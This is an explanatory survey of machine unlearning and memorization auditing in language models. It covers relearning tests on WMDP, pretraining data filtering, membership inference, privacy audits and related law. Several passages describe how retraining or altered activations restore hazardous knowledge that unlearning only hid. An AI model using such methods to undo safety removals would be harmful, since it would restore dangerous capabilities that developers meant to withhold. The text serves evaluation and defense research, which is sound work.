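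Many practical methods are further limited because they use only the trained model and the documents to be removed. Gradient ascent, for example, reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on those documents. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that such a method cannot always match retraining unless the model has memorized extra information about the rest of its data.

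One basic example is a model that separates low numbers from high ones and stores only the smallest number labeled "high". Suppose this number is 30 in each of two training sets, but the next smallest is 40 in one and 70 in the other. Retraining without the 30 would give 40 for the first set and 70 for the second. The removal method receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it can't produce the right result for both.

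The model could avoid this by storing more than it needs for its task. With 1,000 examples drawn from a million possible values, a model trained the ordinary way stores about log₂(1,000,000/1,000), or 10 bits, of information from its data. To support the deletion of any 100 examples, it must store on the order of 100 × 10 = 1,000 bits.

The theorem applies to methods that must succeed on every dataset and every removal request, and the storage figures are for very simple learners, so a particular removal from a language model may still work. But a developer who has discarded the remaining data generally cannot guarantee that removal matches retraining without the removed data. Differentially private training is an exception for a single record, because retraining without that record would hardly change the model.

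### From documents to a subject

Even perfect evidence about each document would not show whether a model knows a subject. Researchers often measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a benchmark that Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its roughly 3,700 four-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and were written as harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge. Specifying one of four answers takes at most 2 bits, so a model needs at most about 7,400 bits to answer every question correctly.

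The benchmark's developers also assembled 24,453 documents related to its biology questions, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used these documents in its experiments. If each document left 0.3 bits in a model, with no overlap between documents, the total would be about 7,300 bits, nearly enough for the answers to the whole benchmark. But 0.3 bits makes a document only 1.23 times as probable as it is under a reference model. Extraction would fail, and a membership test could hardly distinguish the document from one that wasn't in the training data.

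Other measures of single documents have the same gap. When a model learns a fact from hundreds of documents, each document can have an influence score close to zero, and a privacy guarantee for one sequence may not limit what the model learns from many sequences together.

Some of a model's dangerous knowledge may come from harmless documents. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that general knowledge often narrows down the possible answers to a factual question. Anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can rule out most dates for its founding. Similarly, a model that has learned ordinary biology can rule out some wrong answers about dangerous biology, even if its training data contained nothing on that subject.

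A network's total capacity is even less useful as evidence. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 6.9 billion parameters can store about 25 billion bits. The benchmark's answers would fit in about 2,100 parameters, or about three ten-millionths of that capacity. The full text of the 24,453 documents, about 150 million tokens, would take up less than 2% at 3 bits per token. Capacity estimates are far too rough to show whether a model has lost so little information.

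### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger define complete removal with mutual information. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody can guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after removal. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

This means that if the true answer had been different, the weights would not be predictably different.

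Nobody can rerun history with a different answer, so they test for the information indirectly. They divide the removed facts at random into a set T for retraining and a set V for testing, choosing facts so that knowing T does not help anyone guess V. They then retrain the unlearned model on T and ask it about V. The retrained model depends only on T, the earlier weights and chance, so

I(V, retrained model) ≤ I(V, T) + I(V, earlier weights | T)

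If T contains no information about V, the first term on the right is zero, so any information about V in the retrained model must have come from the earlier weights.

In previous relearning tests, researchers usually retrained the model on the same facts they asked about, or on closely related ones. When a fact returned, they could not be sure whether retraining had uncovered it or taught it again. If they retrain on facts independent of the ones they ask about, they can retrain for longer without this problem.

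Deeb and Roger applied the test to Llama 3 8B with three removal methods. The first combined gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text. The second, RMU, comes from the developers of WMDP and disturbs the network's internal values when it processes dangerous text. The third trained the model on wrong answers. The facts came from a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, a general knowledge test, and a list of twentieth-century events and their years. For each collection, Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They set the strength of removal so that accuracy on other subjects fell by no more than 5%.

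They divided the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, this ratio was at least 88% with every method. Even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the years.

The ratio somewhat exaggerates how much knowledge returned, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 64%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a ratio of 39%. But a model with a ratio of 88% would score about 56%, far above guessing.

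The results were different for random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had recently taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the ratio stayed below 35%, not far above guessing. It was still high with RMU. Many studies test removal on invented facts taught this way, which may make a method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

To check the test, Deeb and Roger built a model in which the facts were certain to remain. They taught it birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then tried to remove some of the birthdays while changing only the second half, so whatever the first half had stored was still there.

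An accuracy can be turned into a minimum number of stored bits. If the four answers are equally likely beforehand and the model gets a share a of them right, it holds an average of at least

2 − h(a) − (1 − a) × log₂ 3 bits per question

where h is the coin entropy used in the section on accurate models.

| State of the model | Accuracy on the birthdays | Minimum bits per question |
|---|---|---|
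| After learning them | 98% | 1.83 |
| After removal | 35% | 0.04 |
| After retraining on other birthdays | 83% | 1.07 |

The model's answers after removal were consistent with it holding as little as 0.04 bits per question, but it held at least 27 times that amount. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a control model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and its best score was 31%. Practice with the question format therefore explains very little of the recovery.

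### Do newer removal methods pass?

Łucki and colleagues restored an unlearned model's full score on biology questions by altering its internal values while it ran, without changing any of its weights. The model had not been retrained, so it must still have contained the knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports their conclusion that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it.

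Results from 2026 are mostly similar. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Retraining raised average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a refined version of RMU. Some other models recovered little, but unlearning had damaged them so badly that they no longer worked properly on other text either. These models may have kept the facts but lost the ability to express them.

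*BLADE* (2026) describes a method that almost completely suppressed invented facts in an ordinary test, where another language model judged the answers. The method scored 0.97 out of 1 on the smallest set of facts, compared with 0.83 for the next best. Its performance fell after a single pass of retraining on the removed facts. The model could have relearned the facts from the retraining material, so this drop does not prove that they had remained in the weights.

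A test of this kind needs a comparison with a model that never learned the facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes one. Invented facts returned more slowly with its method than with several older ones, but a model retrained from scratch without the facts was slower still to learn them. The unlearned model therefore kept something that helped it relearn the facts, though this could be general familiarity with the material rather than the answers themselves.

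*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains a model on some of the removed facts and tests it on others. It compares models that scored almost the same immediately after removal, so differences in recovery can't come from starting accuracy. The paper's removal method consistently reduced recovery of the held-out facts, which is better evidence of removal than a low score before retraining.

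Another approach is to transfer the wanted abilities to a new network through distillation, in which the new network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that when the teacher has undergone unlearning, a student with random initial weights picks up the desired abilities but not the removed ones.

The information argument helps explain why. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so it can learn about the removed facts only from the teacher's outputs. If removal has hidden a fact so that no output depends on it, the fact cannot reach the student, even though it is still in the teacher. But outputs that look harmless can still carry faint traces of the removed facts, and a student trained on enough of these outputs might pick them up.

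The paper also describes an experiment in which a model that had the unwanted knowledge was trained to imitate one that had never been exposed to it. Those outputs are an ideal target for removal, yet a few steps of retraining brought the knowledge back. The weights can still hold the knowledge when the outputs match those of a model that never had it, so no test of ordinary outputs alone can confirm removal.

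Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation. A version that needs less partly overwrites a copy of the unlearned model with random noise, then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair the rest. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The method also made removal more robust on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues note that this work tested only models with at most 500 million parameters and retraining attacks of at most 500 steps, so it is unclear how well the method would work for large models.

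### Models that never saw the material

A developer can also remove the dangerous documents before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 6.9-billion-parameter language models, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used another model to extract technical terms from the 24,453 biology documents. Their strongest filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

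A second version added a classifier that checked the documents flagged in the final phase and kept those it rated harmless. This reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the models did no worse on tests of unrelated knowledge. A filter like this doesn't have to be perfect, since a model usually retains little of a missed document that appears only once in training.

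O'Brien and colleagues had to correct WMDP's biology benchmark before using it to test for missing knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its questions right. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also prepared a second set of 1,076 questions for which the model scores each answer separately and cannot compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second set.

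They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains adapters to scramble the network's processing of dangerous text. Both lowered scores on the biology questions by similar amounts. After retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, the scores of the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models serve as a control, showing that the Wikipedia text did not teach the answers, so the models with circuit breaking must still have had them in their weights.

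O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the dangerous subject itself, making two passes over the biology documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. In this experiment, retraining had to teach the models knowledge that their weights lacked.

These models were far weaker than current ones. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public biology questions, and they tested factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a dangerous project. The filtered models also did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could make up for much of what filtering had removed. Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use such passages, but none of the defenses,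 alone or combined, held up when a model was both retrained and given the passages.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can produce insults or agree to a harmful request without specialized knowledge.

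Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried removing data on a much larger scale. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish by November 4, 2026. In the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

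Several differences may explain why removal had much less effect here than in the biology experiments. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so the new training started from weights that already had some hacking ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the company removed security data from two later stages, mid-training (which follows the main phase) and reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing data from later training, not what a model would be like if it had never seen the material.

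Hacking is also harder to separate from harmless skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot kept general coding in the training data. People who understand how programs work can often find their flaws, and the same seems to be true of models. Triantafillou and colleagues say their definition of unlearning applies only where a well-defined set of training documents accounts for the knowledge. For much of the skill of finding software flaws, the only such set may be the code that a useful programming model has to learn.

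### When retraining recovers nothing

If retraining fails to recover the tested facts, different settings or a different amount of retraining might still recover them. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make retraining difficult. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as by retraining the original model. A tester who stopped the search early would have wrongly reported that RepNoise had worked.

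A removal method may also hide facts separately, in different parts of the network. Retraining on T restores V only if removal suppressed both in a similar way, so Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss facts hidden separately. Developers who tune a method until it passes the test could unintentionally cause this kind of hiding.

Small samples add uncertainty. Deeb and Roger put the margin of error for two runs of 157 questions at up to 5.5 percentage points, so a model whose true accuracy is 30% can appear to be guessing. The formula for bits also gives only a minimum. If a model scores 25% after retraining, it may hold zero bits, but it could also hold the full 2 bits per question in a form that this retraining could not recover.

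The test also covers only knowledge that divides into independent facts. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability that doesn't divide this way, because practice on some tasks improves performance on others. If a model regains such an ability, it may have relearned it during retraining, so the argument from mutual information no longer applies.

If retraining fails to recover the facts, this is stronger evidence of removal when the model still works well on other subjects and the same retraining recovers facts from a model known to hide them. The evidence is stronger still if the unlearned model learns the subject no faster than a model that never saw it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, which makes that comparison possible, but few developers can afford to train such a model for each subject they want to remove.

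These tests can support an estimate of how much effort it would take to restore the knowledge. Even 10,000 steps of retraining require little computation, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computation, since creating WMDP and its documents cost more than $200,000. But nobody has measured how the effort spent on such material relates to how much a model learns from it.

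## Can an audit show what a model absorbed from sensitive data?

An audit can establish a minimum for how much a model absorbed from sensitive data, but not a maximum. It works better for a large collection of records than for one record, and best when the auditor can choose at random which records go into training. An auditor might, for example, want to know whether a developer trained a language model on a particular clinical note. The note's contents may appear in only one document, unlike hazardous knowledge, which comes from thousands, so the auditor has to look for the trace of a single text.

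### Testing one record

Morris and colleagues ran the simplest membership test, a loss cutoff, on their own models and found that its success depends on the size of the dataset, D, relative to the network's capacity, C:

F1 = ½ × [1 + c₁ × σ(c₂ × (D/C + c₃))]

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the fitted constants are c₁ = 1.34, c₂ = −0.034 and c₃ = −33.14. (The paper prints the ratio as C/D, but only D/C fits these constants and the paper's own predictions.) The F1 score is close to 1 for small datasets and falls to 0.5, the result of guessing, for very large ones. To check the formula, they trained two larger models on datasets whose sizes should give particular scores:

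| Training tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Model with 1.56 billion parameters | Model with 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The formula was accurate at both ends and off by 4 to 9 points in the middle. Current models are trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the formula predicts a score of 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter model from the section on capacity was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

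The test fails because what the model retains about a document is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between texts. That model can retain only about 2 bits per 1,000-token document on average. If the code lengths of similar clinical notes varied with a standard deviation of 300 bits, a note from the training data would have a lower loss than one from outside it 50.2% of the time. Subtracting the code length under a reference model removes much of this variation. If it cut the standard deviation to 20 bits, the figure would rise to 52.8%.

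Hayes and colleagues used LiRA, one of the strongest attacks that rely on reference models. The attacker trains many models on random subsets of a pool of texts, as in measurements of counterfactual memorization. Each subset contains half the pool. The attacker then checks whether the audited model's loss on a text is more typical of models trained with that text or without it.

Each attack used 128 reference models. The audited models made one pass over their data, at 20 tokens per parameter. The formula for loss cutoffs predicts practically no success under these conditions. The chance that a training text outscored a text from outside the training data was 69.9% for a model with 85 million parameters and 55.3% for one with a billion, with no steady trend in between. Repeated passes made the attack more successful. For a model with 44 million parameters, the chance was 62.0% after one pass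 over a dataset and 74.4% after two passes over half of it.

These averages are weak evidence about any one note. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were in the training data. Half of all the candidates were training texts, so a score in this range multiplies the odds of membership by about 2.5. If only 1% of the notes being tested had been in the training data, a note with such a score would have only a 2.4% chance of being one of them. Many membership verdicts also changed when Hayes and colleagues repeated the training with the data in a different order.

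An outside auditor usually can't run this attack on a large model, because it requires similar training data and enough computation to train many models of comparable size.

### Tests that detect the wrong difference

Earlier studies reported higher success, with training texts outscoring outside texts about 80% of the time. Hayes and colleagues point out that these studies used outside texts written after the model's training cutoff. A test can then separate the two sets by their topics and vocabulary without detecting membership. An auditor could make the same mistake with clinical notes if the hospital changed its template between the training notes and the comparison notes.

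One way to catch this error is to try to separate the two sets without using the model. *FiMMIA* (2025) trains a simple classifier on surface features of the texts or images. If both sets come from the same source, the classifier should do no better than guessing. The paper reports that most recent benchmarks it checked failed this test badly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that such "blind" methods can far outperform published attacks on the same benchmarks.

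Wang and colleagues build a fairer comparison from models whose developers have published the training data and snapshots taken during training. They count texts the model was trained on shortly before a snapshot as members and texts it was trained on shortly afterwards as non-members. If the developer shuffled the data, the two groups differ only by chance. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) instead matches members and non-members in quality, date range and vocabulary. A second version matches only the number and length of the texts, so researchers can measure how much of an attack's success depends on the other differences between the groups.

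Even a matched comparison only distinguishes sentences that were in the training data from those that weren't, although a sentence may occur there once or thousands of times. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) counted the exact copies of each sentence in the public training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The sentences had 10 to 16 words and came from the middle of six well-known novels. Most of the comparison sentences were of the same kind but had one word replaced by a near-synonym, and Nik Khah checked that these altered versions did not occur in the data.

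For these ordinary sentences, a model with a billion parameters had a lower loss on the training sentence 60% of the time. This figure did not rise with the number of copies. It was 66% for sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 57% for those with 100 to 999. For twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, it was 83%. When Nik Khah used the same model and the same twelve lines but compared them with newly written modern sentences, the figure rose to 94%.

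The altered sentences were also a biased comparison. In more than 90% of pairs, the model gave the original a higher probability, by about the same margin whether the training data contained one copy of it or several hundred. If an auditor changed a word in a clinical note and the model assigned a higher probability to the original, the auditor would therefore learn mainly that the original word fits better.

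To avoid comparing different sentences, Nik Khah measured the loss (prediction error) of an OLMo model and a Pythia model on each sentence. A typical sentence from *Moby-Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo's training data and ten times in Pythia's. If copies matter, OLMo's loss relative to Pythia's should be lower on sentences with a larger difference in copies than on other sentences from the same book. Across 747 sentences, the correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. It was −0.07 for models with about 13 billion, which could be chance.

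The evidence is faint for sentences with fewer than about a thousand copies. Sentences with more copies are famous lines, which are common in both datasets, so we cannot separate the effect of the copies from whatever else makes a line famous.

This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which an 8-billion-parameter model nearly always had a lower loss on planted passages it had seen 64 times. But their passages were 1,000 characters long, so small reductions in loss per token could add up to more. They also chose the planted passages at random, which made the comparison fair at every number of copies. Nik Khah names random planting and larger models as two ways around the problem. In the largest OLMo model tested, the preference for the original sentence did grow with the number of copies, but this result depends heavily on the twelve famous lines.

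### Adding up faint traces

A trace that is undetectable in one record can be obvious in a large collection. In the earlier example, the notes had a trace of 2 bits and a standard deviation of 20 bits. If the auditor compares the average of 10,000 training notes with the average of 10,000 others, the random error in the difference is about 0.28 bits. The 2-bit trace is about seven times as large, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. However, averaging does not remove systematic differences between the two groups. If a new template made the other notes 2 bits harder to predict, the result would look the same.

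Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, avoid this problem by using the order of the training data. They wanted to help developers prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. Models retain recent text slightly better, so a model should assign slightly higher probability to texts that came later in its training run. If the developer shuffled the data at random, a text's position is unrelated to its topic, date or style. A correlation between position and probability can then arise only by chance or because the model comes from that training run.

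The test takes n training texts and ranks them twice, once by position and once by

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the probability under the audited model and p₀ the probability under an independent reference model. If ρ is the correlation between the two rankings, the strength of the evidence is

t = ρ × √[(n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)]

Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.01. With 1,000 texts, t is about 0.3, which could easily arise by chance. With a million texts, t is 10, and the probability of an unrelated model producing a value that large is below 10⁻²². The correlations that Kuditipudi and colleagues measured were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1.

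Researchers applied the test to 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance that an unrelated model would give a result that strong was at most about one in 100 million. They queried each Pythia model with about 100,000 tokens and each OLMo model with about 5 million. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. The test also showed that a popular Pythia model is probably mislabeled. Its documentation says it was trained on deduplicated data, but it matched the order of the original data instead.

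To run the test, an auditor needs the order in which the texts appeared in training and the probability the model assigns to each. If a service returns only text, the auditor can estimate the probabilities from its answers. The order is harder to get because few developers publish their training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A hospital's notes could be used the same way if the developer had shuffled them into the rest of the training data.

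A positive result would show that the notes as a group had left a trace in the model, but it would not identify any note that the model had retained especially well. A correlation of 0.01 means that position accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the variation in rank, and the test does not give the number of bits the model retained about each note.

### Planting records at random

An auditor who is involved before training can create a fair comparison by choosing records at random. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses this idea to measure ε, the parameter of differential privacy. Earlier audits compared models trained with and without a chosen record and needed hundreds of training runs. This method needs only one because it tests many records at once.

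The auditor prepares a set of test records, flips a coin for each, and includes it in training only if the coin lands heads. The test records can be real or they can be canaries, which are artificial records designed to be easy to detect. After training, the auditor scores each record for evidence that the model trained on it, for example using the model's loss on that record. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring records were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

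If training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε and a negligible δ, each guess is right with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

This probability is 50% for ε = 0 and 88% for ε = 2. Steinke and colleagues prove that the auditor is no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than if each guess were independently correct with this probability. Too many correct guesses therefore rule out small values of ε.

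Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 80 right. If each guess had a 72% chance of being right, a result this good would occur about 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 72%. Solving e^ε/(e^ε + 1) = 0.72 gives ε of about 0.95, so the leakage is at least that large. The table shows the same calculation for other results:

| Correct guesses | Lower bound on ε at 95% confidence |
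|---|---|
| 52 of 100 | 0 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.95 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 1.25 |
| 100 of 100 | 3.5 |

The last row shows why the result is never an upper limit on leakage. If a model had stored every test record in full, the auditor would make 100 correct guesses, but the same might happen with a model whose ε is 3.5, and 100 guesses are too few to distinguish them. If only 52 guesses are correct, the model may have retained almost nothing, or the auditor's score may have missed what it retained. A better score could raise the bound without changing the true leakage. The model may also leak more about an unusual note that the auditor didn't include than about the test records.

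Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4. With access to the weights at every step, they obtained a lower bound of 1.8, so the true value could be anywhere between 1.8 and 4. If an audit gave a lower bound above the proven limit, the proof or the program would have to contain an error, apart from the small chance of a false alarm. The upper limit can come only from the way the developer trained the model.

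The coin-flip audit measures whether the model reveals that a record was present, which is at most one bit per record. An auditor can measure how much of a record's content the model holds by planting canaries that contain random digits, as Tan and colleagues did with their identifiers. The number of bits measured this way is also a minimum.

A hospital could use the same design without inventing any patients. It could give the developer a random half of 1,000 notes and keep the other half as the comparison. The hospital has to split the notes before training, and the 500 it keeps can't be used for training.

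### Fine-tuned models and shared adapters

The average of 2 bits per document applies to models trained on trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a few thousand documents. At 3 bits per token, 2,000 clinical notes of 500 tokens each contain about 3 million bits. The 10-megabyte adapter from the section on capacity can hold more than 25 times that amount, so its size does not prevent it from storing the notes.

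Fine-tuned models are also easier to audit because the original model is often public and can serve as a reference that wasn't trained on the fine-tuning data. Anyone who downloads a shared adapter can calculate a note's code length with and without the adapter. But the difference includes whatever the adapter learned about clinical notes in general, so the auditor still needs similar notes that the developer left out of the fine-tuning data.

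In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tried to identify, before fine-tuning, which texts a model was at risk of memorizing. They fine-tuned models for one pass on a million 128-token sequences from each of six collections. They counted a sequence as memorized if it passed the standard 50-token extraction test, and excluded sequences that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

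For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the share of memorized sequences ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.1% for chatbot conversations and 4.6% for company emails, the two collections with the most personal material. Much of the memorized text in these two collections is probably repeated or templated, such as disclaimers and forwarded messages, so these figures don't measure how often the model leaked secrets.

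Borkar and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorize. The classifier uses only the text and the original model. Its most useful features are how predictable the sequence already is and how much one training step on it would lower its loss. The classifier scored a memorized sequence higher than a non-memorized one between 90% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the collection. Training it requires results from one earlier fine-tuning run, which can use different data. The classifier transferred well between most collections but less well to chatbot conversations.

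They also removed the 10% of sequences with the highest scores and fine-tuned again. The table shows the share of sequences that a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters memorized:

| Collection | All data | Random 10% removed | Highest-scoring 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |
| Computer code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
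| Books | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0% |
| General web text | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |

Accuracy on five standard tests changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The method was weakest on conversations, where a developer has most reason to use it, and Borkar and colleagues did not test clinical notes. The method also predicts only exact recall, so a zero in the last column does not mean the model retained nothing. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised memorization by a factor of 2.5 to 7, depending on the collection.

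### Privacy risks outside the weights

In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that researchers pay too much attention to the recall of training data compared with other privacy risks. A chatbot provider may keep a patient's conversations for years, and a hacker or a court order may expose them. An AI agent with access to medical files may pass their contents to someone else. A model can also infer a person's location from a photograph or assemble scattered public facts into a profile. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a hidden comment on a web page, the kind of detail people use to recover passwords.

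These risks can all arise when the weights hold no information about the person, so an audit of the weights would miss them even if it measured retention perfectly.

Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. They found that 92% dealt with either memorization of training data or cryptographic protection of users' conversations, and less than 8% with leaks through agents, inference or the collection of public facts. The 92% combines two subjects, so it overstates the attention to memorization alone, and a count of papers does not measure harm. But their argument that other leaks deserve more attention holds for many uses of a general chatbot. Memorization is a more direct concern for a model that a hospital has fine-tuned on its own notes and wants to share.

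### Personal data and copies in law

EU data protection law applies to a model if the model contains personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out a test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data and that queries could produce such data, even unintentionally. Authorities must decide case by case and consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection*, these means include membership inference.

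A developer who claims that a model is anonymous is therefore claiming an upper limit, which an audit can't prove. But the legal standard is less strict than a mathematical guarantee because it covers only means that people might realistically use, so failed attacks count as evidence. The EDPB includes resistance to state-of-the-art attacks among the things a developer can document. The value of this evidence depends on how strong the attacks were, so a developer who tried only loss cutoffs on a fine-tuned model would have shown very little.

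Audit results can affect whether a model remains lawful to use. The EDPB considers that unlawful processing of personal data to build a model should not affect the model's later use if the developer can demonstrate that the finished model is anonymous and operates without personal data.

Copyright cases depend on whether the weights contain a copy of a work. On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that manages music rights, over the lyrics of nine songwriters. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court treated both the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics in its output as reproductions. The court held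 that the exception for text and data mining covers preparing training data but not the training itself.

The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists it as pending at the higher regional court in Munich. In the same month, a British court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It found that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.

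When Lemley and Cooper reviewed the question in 2026, American courts had not decided whether a model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that it does only if extracting the work is straightforward, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the related lawsuits.) If the weights do contain a copy, training the model and downloading it are both acts of copying, even if nobody ever asks for the text. Fair use could still be a defense.

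Under that approach, membership evidence would matter little. Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter novel, but not of most books in its training data. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that even extraction does not establish that the model holds a copy in the legal sense, because the user chooses the prompt and may supply much of the information. The amount of information in the prompt varies widely. A few opening words were enough for the Harry Potter novel, whereas the prompts that recovered most of *Beloved* were 800 tokens long and contain about 2,400 bits each, at 3 bits per token.
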